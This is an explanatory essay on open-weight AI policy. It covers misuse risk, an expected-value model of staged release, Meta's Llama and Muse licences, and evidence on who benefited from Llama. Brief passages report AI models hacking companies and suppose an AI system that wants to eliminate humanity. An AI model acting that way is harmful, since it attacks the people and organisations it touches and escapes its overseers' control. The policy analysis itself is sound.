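In 2023 Amodei said that small and medium-sized open models were fine and that even the largest released so far carried fairly limited risks, but he worried about their successors. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on the steps in causing biological harm that require knowledge nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected that, without safeguards, models might fill in all of the steps within two to three years.

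If Amodei was right, such models would fail Zuckerberg's search-engine test. But he described the findings only in outline and offered senators the details in private, so the public couldn't check them. His three years ended in July 2026. A week after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out that summer, Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* said China's open models didn't yet appear able to do much damage.

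In his 2026 statement, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, found Amodei's statement ambiguous. He wrote that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, Amodei's support for harmless open models might soon cover only weak ones. Amodei didn't say in 2026 what should happen to an open model that fails its tests, but in 2023 he had suggested that Congress could require models to pass before deployment. That rule would let the government block the strongest open models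 individually without banning open models as a category. Anthropic and other companies that sell closed models would benefit commercially, a conflict of interest that Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out.

Bengio is more concerned with who decides whether weights are released. He wrote in 2024 that open models might well be doing more good than harm to safety, since academics could study them, but he wanted elected governments, not chief executives, to decide when that was no longer true. He asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. The US National Institutes of Health does publish the smallpox genome, so the answer is less obvious than he suggests. A sequence is of little use to someone without the skill to make the virus, so the comparison depends on how much of that skill a model could supply.

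Aguirre (2025), of the Future of Life Institute, goes furthest. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that matches or exceeds human experts at a wide range of tasks without supervision. He compares releasing AGI to introducing cane toads, which multiply in a new country until nobody can get rid of them. But he also expects AGI to leak or be stolen if companies keep it closed, so he doesn't want anyone to build it until they can control it.

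His reply to Zuckerberg's 2026 essay was consistent with this. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that he cited at least three recent occasions when AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. He called on governments to pause advanced AI development. His evidence also counts against closed laboratories, because keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee control over what a model does.

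### Publishing now or waiting

Suppose a developer has finished testing a model, and publishing the weights would bring the public 100 units of benefit. There is a small chance, p, that the tests missed a dangerous capability, in which case publishing would also cause 2,000 units of harm. The developer can publish today, or host the model safely for six months while testers keep looking. Assume the testers will find the danger if it exists. Waiting reduces the benefit by D units because the model ages.

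Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous and D the value lost by publishing late. On average, publishing today is worth 100 − 2,000p, and waiting is worth (1 − p)(100 − D), because a developer who waits publishes late if the model is harmless and not at all if it is dangerous.

| Chance of danger | Publish today | Wait, if delay costs 2 | Wait, if delay costs 10 | Wait, if delay costs 40 |
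|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 97.9 | 89.9 | 59.9 |
| 1% | 80 | 97.0 | 89.1 | 59.4 |
| 5% | 0 | 93.1 | 85.5 | 57.0 |

Publishing today is better when p is below D/(1,900 + D). That threshold is about 0.5% if the loss from delay, D, is 10 units and about 2% if it is 40. Waiting does well in the example because the developer can still publish later but can't undo publication after learning that the model is dangerous.

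The result depends on testers learning something during the delay. If they would find a real danger only half the time, the thresholds double. If they would learn nothing, waiting has no advantage over publishing today, and the choice is only whether to publish at all.

The threshold also depends on the size of the harm. Somebody who fears for humanity's survival might put the harm at a million units, which lowers the threshold to about one in 100,000 if delay does 10 units of harm. No existing test could show that a model is that safe. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether harm on that scale is credible, the question on which Aguirre and LeCun disagree most.

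### Staged release

Staged release lets a developer learn about a model's risks before publishing its weights. The developer might first give hosted access to a few invited testers, then to all customers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Until then, it can stop or go back a step. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* recommends stricter conditions for more advanced models, and suggests that in the future developers might give some weights only to verified users.

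Giving weights only to verified users is risky because the weights can leak, as the first Llama's did. Bengio proposes letting trusted researchers inspect a model under technical controls that stop them from taking it away. Zuckerberg's plan to show the government unfinished models is also a kind of staged release, but PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* notes that he presented it as a way to avoid delaying public access.

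### Many defenders and one attacker

Zuckerberg's hope that many defenders will overcome a few attackers is most plausible for software, where defenders can share fixes. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, calls Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agrees with him on this point. He told Chan and Ortutay that people need shared access to open AI to protect things like voting systems from hackers.

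Extra defenders may add very little protection against a biological attack. Like Andrea Miotti, Amodei fears that such an attack would be much faster than the defence against it. He worries that a capable model could help somebody turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, to show how slow even a good defence is. Suppose designing a vaccine takes one month, and trials, manufacturing and delivery take another ten. A model that designs the vaccine in an afternoon shortens the response from eleven months to about ten. A million more people with the same model wouldn't shorten it further, because they would all wait for the same trials and factories. Infections that double every week increase about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

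Bengio adds that attackers can prepare in secret and release a weapon all at once. He thinks armies rarely use biological weapons because the disease might spread to their own side, a risk that wouldn't deter an AI system that wanted to eliminate humanity. Aguirre points out that the United States and its allies already have leading virologists, so equal access to an expert AI system would help them less than it would help a terrorist group that has none.

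These are good objections to the idea that attackers' and defenders' gains cancel out when both have access to the same models. They show that a pandemic would be hard to stop, but not that a model could enable somebody to start one. An attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work, and Alexander notes that the median death toll of the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero.

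Most defenders, such as vaccine laboratories, also don't need public weights because they can use hosted models. But the safeguards that keep biological knowledge from attackers can also hinder honest biologists. According to Semafor, users who ask Anthropic's Fable even simple biology questions have to switch to a weaker model.

### Theft and rival models

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that bad actors who can't download a model will train their own, or obtain one through blackmail, bribery or theft. Amodei had named much the same routes in his testimony and concluded that laboratories should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Theft makes withholding less effective but not useless because, as Lennart Heim noted, thieves tend to keep a stolen model to themselves.

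The argument about rivals is stronger, because a single company that withholds its model may gain only a few months. In July 2026, Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3, which he expected to become the strongest open model, was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei proposes depend on bad actors lacking the weights, and so fail if comparable open models soon follow. Semafor concluded that a ban on Chinese open models would be futile and that people should prepare for anyone being able to download powerful ones.

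Rival models strengthen the case for publishing, however, only if they would replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. In the example where a delay loses 10 units, suppose other models would cause 90% of the harm anyway. Publishing then adds only 200 units of harm, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 9%. But if those models would also provide 90% of the benefit, every number in the example shrinks by the same proportion and the threshold stays at 0.5%. Rivals could replace more of the harm than of the benefit if the US government stopped American companies from using Chinese models, since criminals would ignore the rule.

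Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, finds it reassuring that open models lag behind closed ones. If closed models stay six months ahead, their developers can warn everyone about a new danger before open models catch up. But the lag exists only because the leading developers withhold their newest models. If Meta had the best model in the world and published its weights immediately, nobody would get that warning.

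Alexander also expects governments to act after a first small disaster, and thinks demanding a ban before then would waste political effort. People would still have their copies of the weights after a ban, so his approach is safe only if the models that cause the first small disaster can't also cause a much larger one. He acknowledges the strongest counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare that models might go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone attempts one. If attempts happened at random, once every two years on average, there would be a 61% chance of none in a given year. He thinks it more likely that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking would alarm governments first.

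### Power in a few hands

Howard's main objection is that withholding would leave the strongest models to groups that can afford to train them or are willing to steal them. Those groups, he wrote, "could become more powerful than any state". Waiting would then no longer be reversible, because a company or government that gained such power in the meantime might never give it up. This is a serious argument against permanent secrecy, but a much weaker one against holding back a single model for six months.

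Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power but doubts that publishing weights would solve it. The cost of training the most advanced models keeps rising, so he expects very few organisations to be able to make them, regardless of who can download the results. He would require those organisations to give outsiders a role in their governance and to disclose what their models can do. In April 2026 he said that models like Anthropic's Mythos showed the urgent need for international institutions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). His plan depends on governments creating these institutions and keeping them independent of the companies. A downloaded model gives its owner some independence immediately, without any such institutions.

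### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to factual questions:

- **What stops attackers now?** If they mainly lack knowledge, a better model could make them much more dangerous. If they mainly lack laboratory skill and equipment, it would help them less.
- **Can testers find dangerous capabilities in time?** Amodei wants tests before release but expects some to fail. Staged release is worth the delay only if testers learn enough from it.
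- **Does defence improve as more people get the model?** Zuckerberg expects that it generally will. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and biology is his main example.
- **How soon will others publish something comparable, and who could use it?** The shorter the delay and the wider the access, the less one company achieves by withholding its model.
- **Can the public regain control over companies that keep their models closed?** Bengio thinks governments could make them accountable, while Howard fears that they would become too powerful.

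## Whether Meta's models are open source

Some critics who want AI companies to publish more object that Meta takes credit for openness it doesn't practise. When Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, the investor Erica Brescia asked how it could justify the phrase without a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023), which quoted her, accused Meta of "open source washing". The research group EleutherAI applauded the release but said Meta was spreading misinformation about the licence, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

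### What the phrase requires

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and then translate it into a form that computers can run. Mondaq's *The Future Of "Open Source" In The Age Of AI* compares this translation to baking a cake, because nobody can turn the result back into its ingredients. The Open Source Initiative, which a group of engineers founded in 1998, publishes the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria. Users must get the source code, and the licence must let them change and share it. The licence must not discriminate against any person or group (point 5) or restrict what people use the software for (point 6).

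The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argued that Llama 2 failed both points, since Meta was offering "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Initiative welcomed the release and didn't question Meta's wish to hold back competitors, but it objected to the term "open source". It defended the ban on use restrictions by pointing out that nobody can predict what software will be good for. Linux now runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets, whose makers didn't have to ask permission to use it.

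That objection concerned only the licence, and the Initiative left open whether a language model could be called "open source". In October 2024 it published a separate definition of open source AI. To meet it, a developer has to release the weights and the code used to train and run the model, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, which may include material it can't legally share.

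Some open source developers thought this too lenient. That July, an LWN reader had explained the underlying idea by comparing a model's weights to the compiled program that a computer runs, and its training data to the source code. On this view, a company that publishes only weights is withholding the source code. The comparison is a little harsh, because people can fine-tune weights much more easily than they can alter a compiled program. But they can't see from the weights how the model came to behave as it does.

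Llama's licences don't qualify as open source even if the newer definition is set aside, as the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* pointed out. It agreed with the Free Software Foundation, an older group that campaigns for users' rights, that the Llama 3.1 licence doesn't grant the basic freedom to use the model for any purpose.

### The Llama licences

Any company with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta to use Llama 2, Tech Newsday reported in *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023). Meta could refuse, and it kept the limit in later versions. The licences count users in the month before a version's release, so a startup that later outgrows the limit can keep using that version. In practice, the clause let Meta block a handful of its largest competitors and affected almost no one else.

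The licences also bind users to an acceptable-use policy. Meta says its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* is meant to promote "safe and fair use". Much of what these policies ban is already criminal, but the Open Source Initiative complained that they also covered controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a model could do a lot of good. It also objected to the rule that users must follow the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

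Such rules give Meta grounds to act against a business that abuses its models. They do little to stop criminals, who have no reason to respect a licence, so they mainly burden people who obey them. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells researchers and government agencies to email the company if the rules prohibit their intended use or are unclear about it. Open source licences are partly meant to make such requests unnecessary. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, lists the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* as "Proprietary Free".

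Llama 2's licence also forbade people to use the model to train any language model except another Llama, so a university couldn't use Llama 2's answers to train a small model of its own design. Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule in Llama 3.1. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name, even if those outputs were only a small part of the training data.

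Products that contain Llama must display the words "Built with Llama", and anyone who passes on copies must include a notice of Meta's copyright. Ordinary open source licences also require notices, but they don't usually restrict what people name their own work.

The restriction on Europe is narrower than Meta's critics sometimes suggest. The Open Source Initiative wrote that the newer licences exclude "any persons in the European Union". But the Llama 4 clause, as quoted by a reader on the Initiative's forum, covers only multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Meta does not license these models to people who live in the EU or companies based there, though they can still use products that others have built with them. Meta introduced the restriction with Llama 3.2, when Europeans could still download the text-only versions. The first Llama 4 models were all multimodal,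 so the same wording excluded European developers from the whole release.

Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for its decision to hold back multimodal models. Whether or not that complaint was fair, a licence that excludes people by where they live fails point 5. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning in August 2024 that Europe's rules might make it miss out on the benefits of open source AI, since Meta's own licence denied Europeans the model.

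### The two Muse licences

Muse Glimmer has none of these restrictions. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry group OpenUK, called its Apache 2.0 terms "markedly different from Llama", but said the model isn't fully open source because Meta kept back the training data, code and other components (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Hugging Face announced Glimmer as "open source", which is true of its licence, but without those components the model doesn't meet the Initiative's definition of open source AI.

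Nvidia offers a version of Muse Glimmer under its own agreement (NVIDIA, *Muse Glimmer*, 2026), which Apache 2.0 allows any company to do without asking Meta. Glimmer was the first model Meta released under that licence, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). It scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, compared with 57 for Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License, for the larger Muse Spark Open. Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. But a company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Products must show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure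 uses. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* adds that affiliates' revenue counts towards the $20 million and that developers may distil the model.

The revenue test is based on a company's total revenue, not on what it earns from the model. A hosting company with $25 million in revenue needs Meta's agreement even if Muse Spark Open brings in only a few thousand dollars, while a bank with $25 billion in revenue can run the model for its own staff without Meta's agreement. Llama's limit required a few very large companies to get permission for any use. The new limit affects many more companies, but only in one line of business.

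Muse Spark Open fails the Open Source Definition on the same two points as Llama 2. Its revenue threshold treats some companies differently from others, and its prohibited uses restrict fields of activity.

### Rival licences

Meta's new terms look much less unusual beside those of the leading Chinese models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has the same $20 million threshold for companies that sell access to it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that the threshold applies to services that let customers control the model's inputs, settings or training data. It doesn't apply to finished products with the model inside, or to companies that only pass requests to someone else's copy of the model.

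Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is closer to open source. noze's *GLM-5.3* found that its licence repeats the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, almost word for word. The only addition requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security check by Z.ai first.

| Model | Licence | Who needs further approval | Label on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | "Built with Llama" |
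| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | None |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Hosting companies with over $20 million a year | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosting companies with over $20 million a year | Only for companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month |
| GLM-5.3 | MIT with one addition | Hosting companies with over $10 billion a year | None |
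| OLMo | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | None |

*Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's comparison, treats GLM-5.3's licence as practically equivalent to the MIT licence for everyone below its revenue threshold. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses permissive licences with no revenue limit.

Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, described two opposite trends in 2026. Google and Meta had adopted Apache 2.0, while Chinese developers at the frontier were adding conditions. Z.ai had used the plain MIT licence up to GLM-5.2, and MiniMax M3 came with a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses. Meta also added conditions when it released a larger model, Muse Spark Open, which complicates the contrast between countries. Z.ai similarly put the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported, and added the extra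 clause only for the full model. A developer gives up less by licensing a smaller model permissively, because hosting companies could not use it to take the developer's best customers.

None of the large commercial models comes with everything needed to rebuild it. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* noted that Moonshot hadn't released all of Kimi K3's training data or training process. The usual example of a fully open model is OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the weights, the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. OLMo shows that a laboratory can release all of this, but the institute has no frontier model or social network to protect.

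### Meta's reply

Meta responded to the 2024 definition by saying that there is no single definition of open source AI, and that earlier definitions don't capture the complexity of modern models. It also said that its restrictions help keep people safe. The Open Source Initiative had partly agreed about the complexity in 2023, when it called AI systems "new human artifacts" and asked for help defining openness for them.

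This is a reasonable answer on training data, which has no close equivalent in software and which a company may not fully own. But it doesn't answer the complaint about licences. A rule that some companies need permission restricts them in the same way whether it covers code or weights, and Meta showed with Muse Glimmer that a standard open source licence works for a model.

Meta also argues that its terms leave most developers unaffected. When it released Muse Spark Open, it wrote that the licence lets "many developers" use the model for free. That's true, and for someone writing an app, the label is probably the only term that matters. But the Open Source Definition requires that a work's developer have no power to choose who may use it. If most people are unaffected today, that is because of where Meta has set its thresholds, which it can change for the next model.

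An agreed definition of open source would also have legal consequences, as DailyAI's *Open Source Initiative disagrees with Meta on ‘open’ AI* (2024) noted. The EU's AI Act exempts open source models from some of its documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explains. The exemption requires a free licence and public weights, but not published training data. Muse Glimmer might qualify, while Muse Spark Open's limits on hosting would probably disqualify it.

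### Which of Meta's claims depend on the word

The benefits of private use hardly depend on whether the model is open source. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open on their own computers is unaffected by the rule that hosting companies need Meta's approval. The main exception is the license's prohibited uses. The United States counts health care as critical infrastructure, so a hospital that runs the model itself would need a lawyer to check whether they cover its work. A power company would need the same advice before using the model to search its control software for flaws, which is the kind of defensive work Zuckerberg gives as a reason for spreading AI widely.

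The licence weakens Meta's claim about power more. Most users of Muse Spark Open will probably rent it from a hosting company, and hosting is the business the licence restricts. A hosting company above a modest size can offer the model only on terms agreed with Meta, which may include payment. Publishing the weights still gives users a choice of suppliers, which a closed model doesn't. But Meta has a say in who the larger suppliers are, whereas nobody has that power over companies that host Linux.

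Releasing only a model's weights hinders outside inspection most. Researchers can test the model as often as they like, study its internal calculations and publish what they find. But they can't reliably tell whether it solved a test problem or had seen the answer in training, whose work it learned from, or whether somebody planted documents to make it misbehave. The Allen Institute lets people match passages that OLMo writes to documents in its training data. Meta discloses far less. In a form summarizing Muse Spark's training data, Meta (2026) was asked to name any models on the market that had produced its synthetic data, meaning training material written by AI. It answered that it had used "a collection of generative AI models".

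Muse Glimmer has the better licence, but its behaviour is no easier to trace to its source. A researcher who finds an unusual behaviour in Glimmer may need to know whether the larger models Meta distilled it from had the same behaviour, and where it came from, but the licence provides no way to find out.

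## Who benefited from Llama

Meta was using the word "democratize" for its language models before Llama existed. In May 2022 it announced OPT-175B in a post about democratizing access to such models. The word can mean several things, and researchers are often vague about it too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers in the field that used the term and found that 75% didn't state the goal of democratization and 59% didn't state how it would be achieved.

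Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four things that AI companies mean by the word:

- wider use, so that more people can benefit from AI systems
- wider development, so that more people can build and alter them
- shared profits, so that the money AI makes doesn't stay with a few companies
- shared control, so that the people AI affects have a say in how companies develop and release it.

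These goals can conflict. If the public shared control and wanted companies to restrict a dangerous model, fewer people could use or develop it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs. It would directly help a fairly small number of researchers, but somebody could also use it to find new poisons. Patients everywhere can benefit from the medicines without having the system.

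Llama's main benefit was that it helped more people develop AI. It also helped more people use AI, though fewer than Meta's download figures suggest. It spread some financial gains without any plan for sharing them, and it gave the public almost no control.

### What a billion downloads measures

Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (March 2025), published two years after the first Llama, treats every download as a step towards giving people everywhere the benefits of AI.

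But download counts are a poor measure of how many people a model helps. A single downloaded copy on a hosting company's servers may answer questions from a million people. An automatic test that downloads the file every night adds 365 downloads a year and may help nobody. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, set up tests that automatically download a small version of Meta's OPT, though hardly anyone uses that model any more.

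Meta's download count also included models that other people had made from Llama. In December, Meta's *The future of AI* (2024) reported 650 million downloads "of Llama and its derivatives". The investment firm BOND charted a 3.4-fold increase in Llama downloads over eight months, but warned in a note that the December figure included derivatives.

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind, including models that classify images or transcribe speech. If Meta had counted the same way, and only on Hugging Face, Llama would account for nearly half of those downloads, but no developer in the study came close to that share. So Meta's figure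 probably includes many repeat downloads, as well as copies from other sites.

Old models also distort download counts, because software keeps fetching them long after people have moved to something better. For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Just one of the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025 was a Llama, a copy of the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 compressed to four bits per weight. It had 1% of the downloads. Meta wasn't among the ten leading developers for that year, though this ranking credits a repackaged Llama to whoever repackaged it.

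Approved licence requests would come closer to a count of users, since people must accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama from its official page. Meta said in December 2024 that approvals had more than doubled in six months. But approvals still miss many users, because people can often avoid asking Meta by downloading a copy that somebody else has posted. Models that required this kind of approval made up less than 4% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined for 2025.

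### Who can run a model

Few people can run the largest models because a computer's memory has to hold all of a model's weights. Rounding each weight from the usual two bytes to one byte or half a byte saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

| Model | Weights | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median download from Hugging Face, 2025 | 0.4 billion | 0.8 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.2 GB |
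| Smallest Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Largest Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |

The computer also needs some memory for the conversation. An ordinary laptop can run the smallest Llama 3.1 at one byte per weight or less. Almost no household could run the largest. At two bytes per weight, it would need eleven of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 GB each and which companies buy for data centres. Muse Spark Open is twice as large as that model. At one byte per weight, it fits on the two Mac Studios that Meta recommends, with about 200 GB to spare.

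The memory also has to be fast. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its weights for each token, so at one byte per weight the computers have to read 42 GB per token. According to Meta, each Mac Studio can read 1.2 terabytes a second. If both machines read at full speed simultaneously, they can produce about 57 tokens a second in a single conversation, which is faster than most people read. Running day and night, they would produce about 1.8 billion tokens a year.

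Meta charges $0.50 per million output tokens for Muse Ember, so 1.8 billion tokens would cost about $900, far less than two such computers. Muse Spark Open is much more capable than Ember, and renting it will cost more. But a hosting company still has an advantage over a home user, because it can read the weights from memory once and use them for many customers' requests. People who buy the hardware are mostly paying for privacy and independence, and few will save money.

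Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model in 2025 was 20.8 billion weights, but half of all downloads were of models with 406 million or fewer. Since 2023, the mean had grown about 25-fold and the median by only a quarter. They conclude that a few well-equipped users have moved to very large models, while most people's computers have improved much more slowly. Part of the gap exists because models that sort text or images, which are usually small, still make up a large share of downloads. But publishing a huge model does little directly for most people who download models.

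### The people and companies that used Llama

The largest group of Llama users reached it through Meta's apps, without downloading the model. Meta reported in December 2024 that its assistant, Meta AI, which ran on Llama, had nearly 600 million monthly users. The assistant would have worked just as well for them if the weights had been secret, so most of the wider use that Llama brought about is not evidence about the effects of open weights. Low prices can also widen access without open weights. Muse Ember is closed, yet it costs less per input token than the average open model did on one large marketplace in 2025.

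For the users who did need the weights, much of the evidence comes from Meta. Its billion-download post describes three cases:

- Spotify used Llama to explain why it was recommending a song or podcast, and to write commentary for its AI DJs.
- Fynopsis, an American startup, used Llama 3.2 to analyse documents and fill in government forms for small companies that were buying or selling businesses.
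- Srimoyee Mukhopadhyay, Minho Park and Taegang Kim, who won a Llama hackathon in Austin, built an app that identifies murals and landmarks from photographs and sends visitors to lesser-known parts of the city.

These are real uses, but Meta chose the examples and doesn't say what the users would have done without Llama. Spotify could easily have afforded a closed model. An app that recognises murals could also have run on one, as long as its makers could pay for it. Fynopsis handles confidential documents, so it has the best reason to want its own copy, but the post credits Llama's skill with images and languages and doesn't mention where the model ran.

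Fortune (2024) named Goldman Sachs, AT&T and Accenture among thousands of companies using Llama for free, and McKay, in *Meta's Llama AI Model Hits 1 Billion Downloads*, added DoorDash. Their use of Llama shows that it was good enough for demanding customers, but it is weak evidence of democratization, because large companies like these have never struggled to get software. Llama instead strengthened their position in bargaining with suppliers.

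Llama gave researchers a model that others could retrieve and rerun to repeat their analyses. If a company withdraws a closed model, nobody can repeat the work done with it. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends considering open-weight models for this reason, but adds that an exact repeat can also depend on the software, hardware and settings. It doesn't advise against closed models in every case, because they often perform better. Its advice applies to any open-weight model, though, and by 2026 researchers had many to choose from besides Meta's.

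People in countries without access to closed AI services have a similar reason to want model weights. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* notes that some AI companies block whole countries, and that users elsewhere may not have a credit card the company accepts. A hospital in either situation can run a downloaded model if it has the computers. The paper's example is DeepSeek. Llama would have been less useful in some places because the Llama 4 licence shut out developers in the European Union.

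The evidence that Llama helped speakers of languages that the big companies neglect comes mostly from single projects, such as the work on India's official languages that LeCun liked to mention. Fine-tuning can improve Llama in such a language. But the original model learned from whatever text Meta collected, and if that text included little of a language, the people fine-tuning the model have to supply the rest. Before Llama, volunteers had tried building a model that was multilingual from the start. In the BigScience project, which Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded, more than 1,000 people spent a year developing BLOOM, which works in 46 languages. Seger and colleagues use BLOOM to show that involving more people in AI development takes money and organisation as well as access to files.

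Meta also lists non-profits and public institutions among Llama's users, though none of its three featured cases is a government. It funded some projects through its Llama Impact Grants, which AI Magazine (2025) put at more than $1.5 million in total. A grant can matter a great deal to a small charity, but the program was small for Meta, whose planned capital spending for 2024 alone was up to $40 billion, about 27,000 times the grant total.

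Companies that host models may have gained the most from open weights in general. Groq, Cerebras, FriendliAI and Together AI all sell access to models that somebody else paid to train. They compete on speed and price, and without open weights they would have had much less to sell.

### Building on Llama

By early 2025, developers had published more than 85,000 variants of Llama on Hugging Face, including Nvidia's Nemotron, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans multiple Llama 4 releases in 2025*. Many of them are probably compressed copies or experiments that few people used. Even so, no closed model has a comparable collection of variants published by outside developers.

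A technique called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lets people with modest computers produce variants of Llama. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a grid. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and trains two thin grids, whose product is added to the original. For a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. If the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, LoRA adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The computer still has to hold the whole model, but training needs far less extra memory.

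Longpre and colleagues found that open development had spread well beyond the large companies. Companies' models made up 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads in earlier years, but their share was marginal by 2025, even when the researchers credited adapted models to the original developer.

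The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures the concentration of downloads by adding up the squares of all market shares. It would be 1 if one developer had every download and 0.1 if ten developers had equal shares. The index fell steeply for models, developers and countries, then began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained market share.

This is independent evidence that open weights can spread development, but most of the credit doesn't belong to Llama. The shift began in late 2022, before the first Llama, after other developers released Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Thousands of hobbyists trained small additions that made it produce images in a particular artistic style. Image models remained a large part of the total, and text generators accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in 2025.

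New intermediaries have also appeared between developers and users, compressing and repackaging other people's models so that ordinary machines can run them. Three, LM Studio's community, Comfy and the MLX community, had over 22% of recent downloads. These groups do much of the practical work of democratizing AI. They also decide which models are easy to use, so a model they ignore will reach fewer people.

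### What users saved

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to estimate the dollar value of open models. They used records from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Open models handled about 21% of the tokens but earned 4% of the revenue. On average they cost $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. In one September week, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, compared with $76,000 for DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer.

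Many customers seemed to be paying too much. Qwen's 235-billion-weight model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming, and a million tokens cost $0.18 instead of $2. A customer who used a billion tokens would have paid $180 instead of $2,000, yet GPT-4.1 had far more use. Nagle and Yue calculated what would happen if everyone in that position switched:

1. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less.
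2. Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's use to it and worked out the saving.
3. Across several tests and ways of choosing the replacement, the median saving was 70.6% of all spending on OpenRouter.
4. They applied that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for such services in 2025, which gave $24.8 billion.

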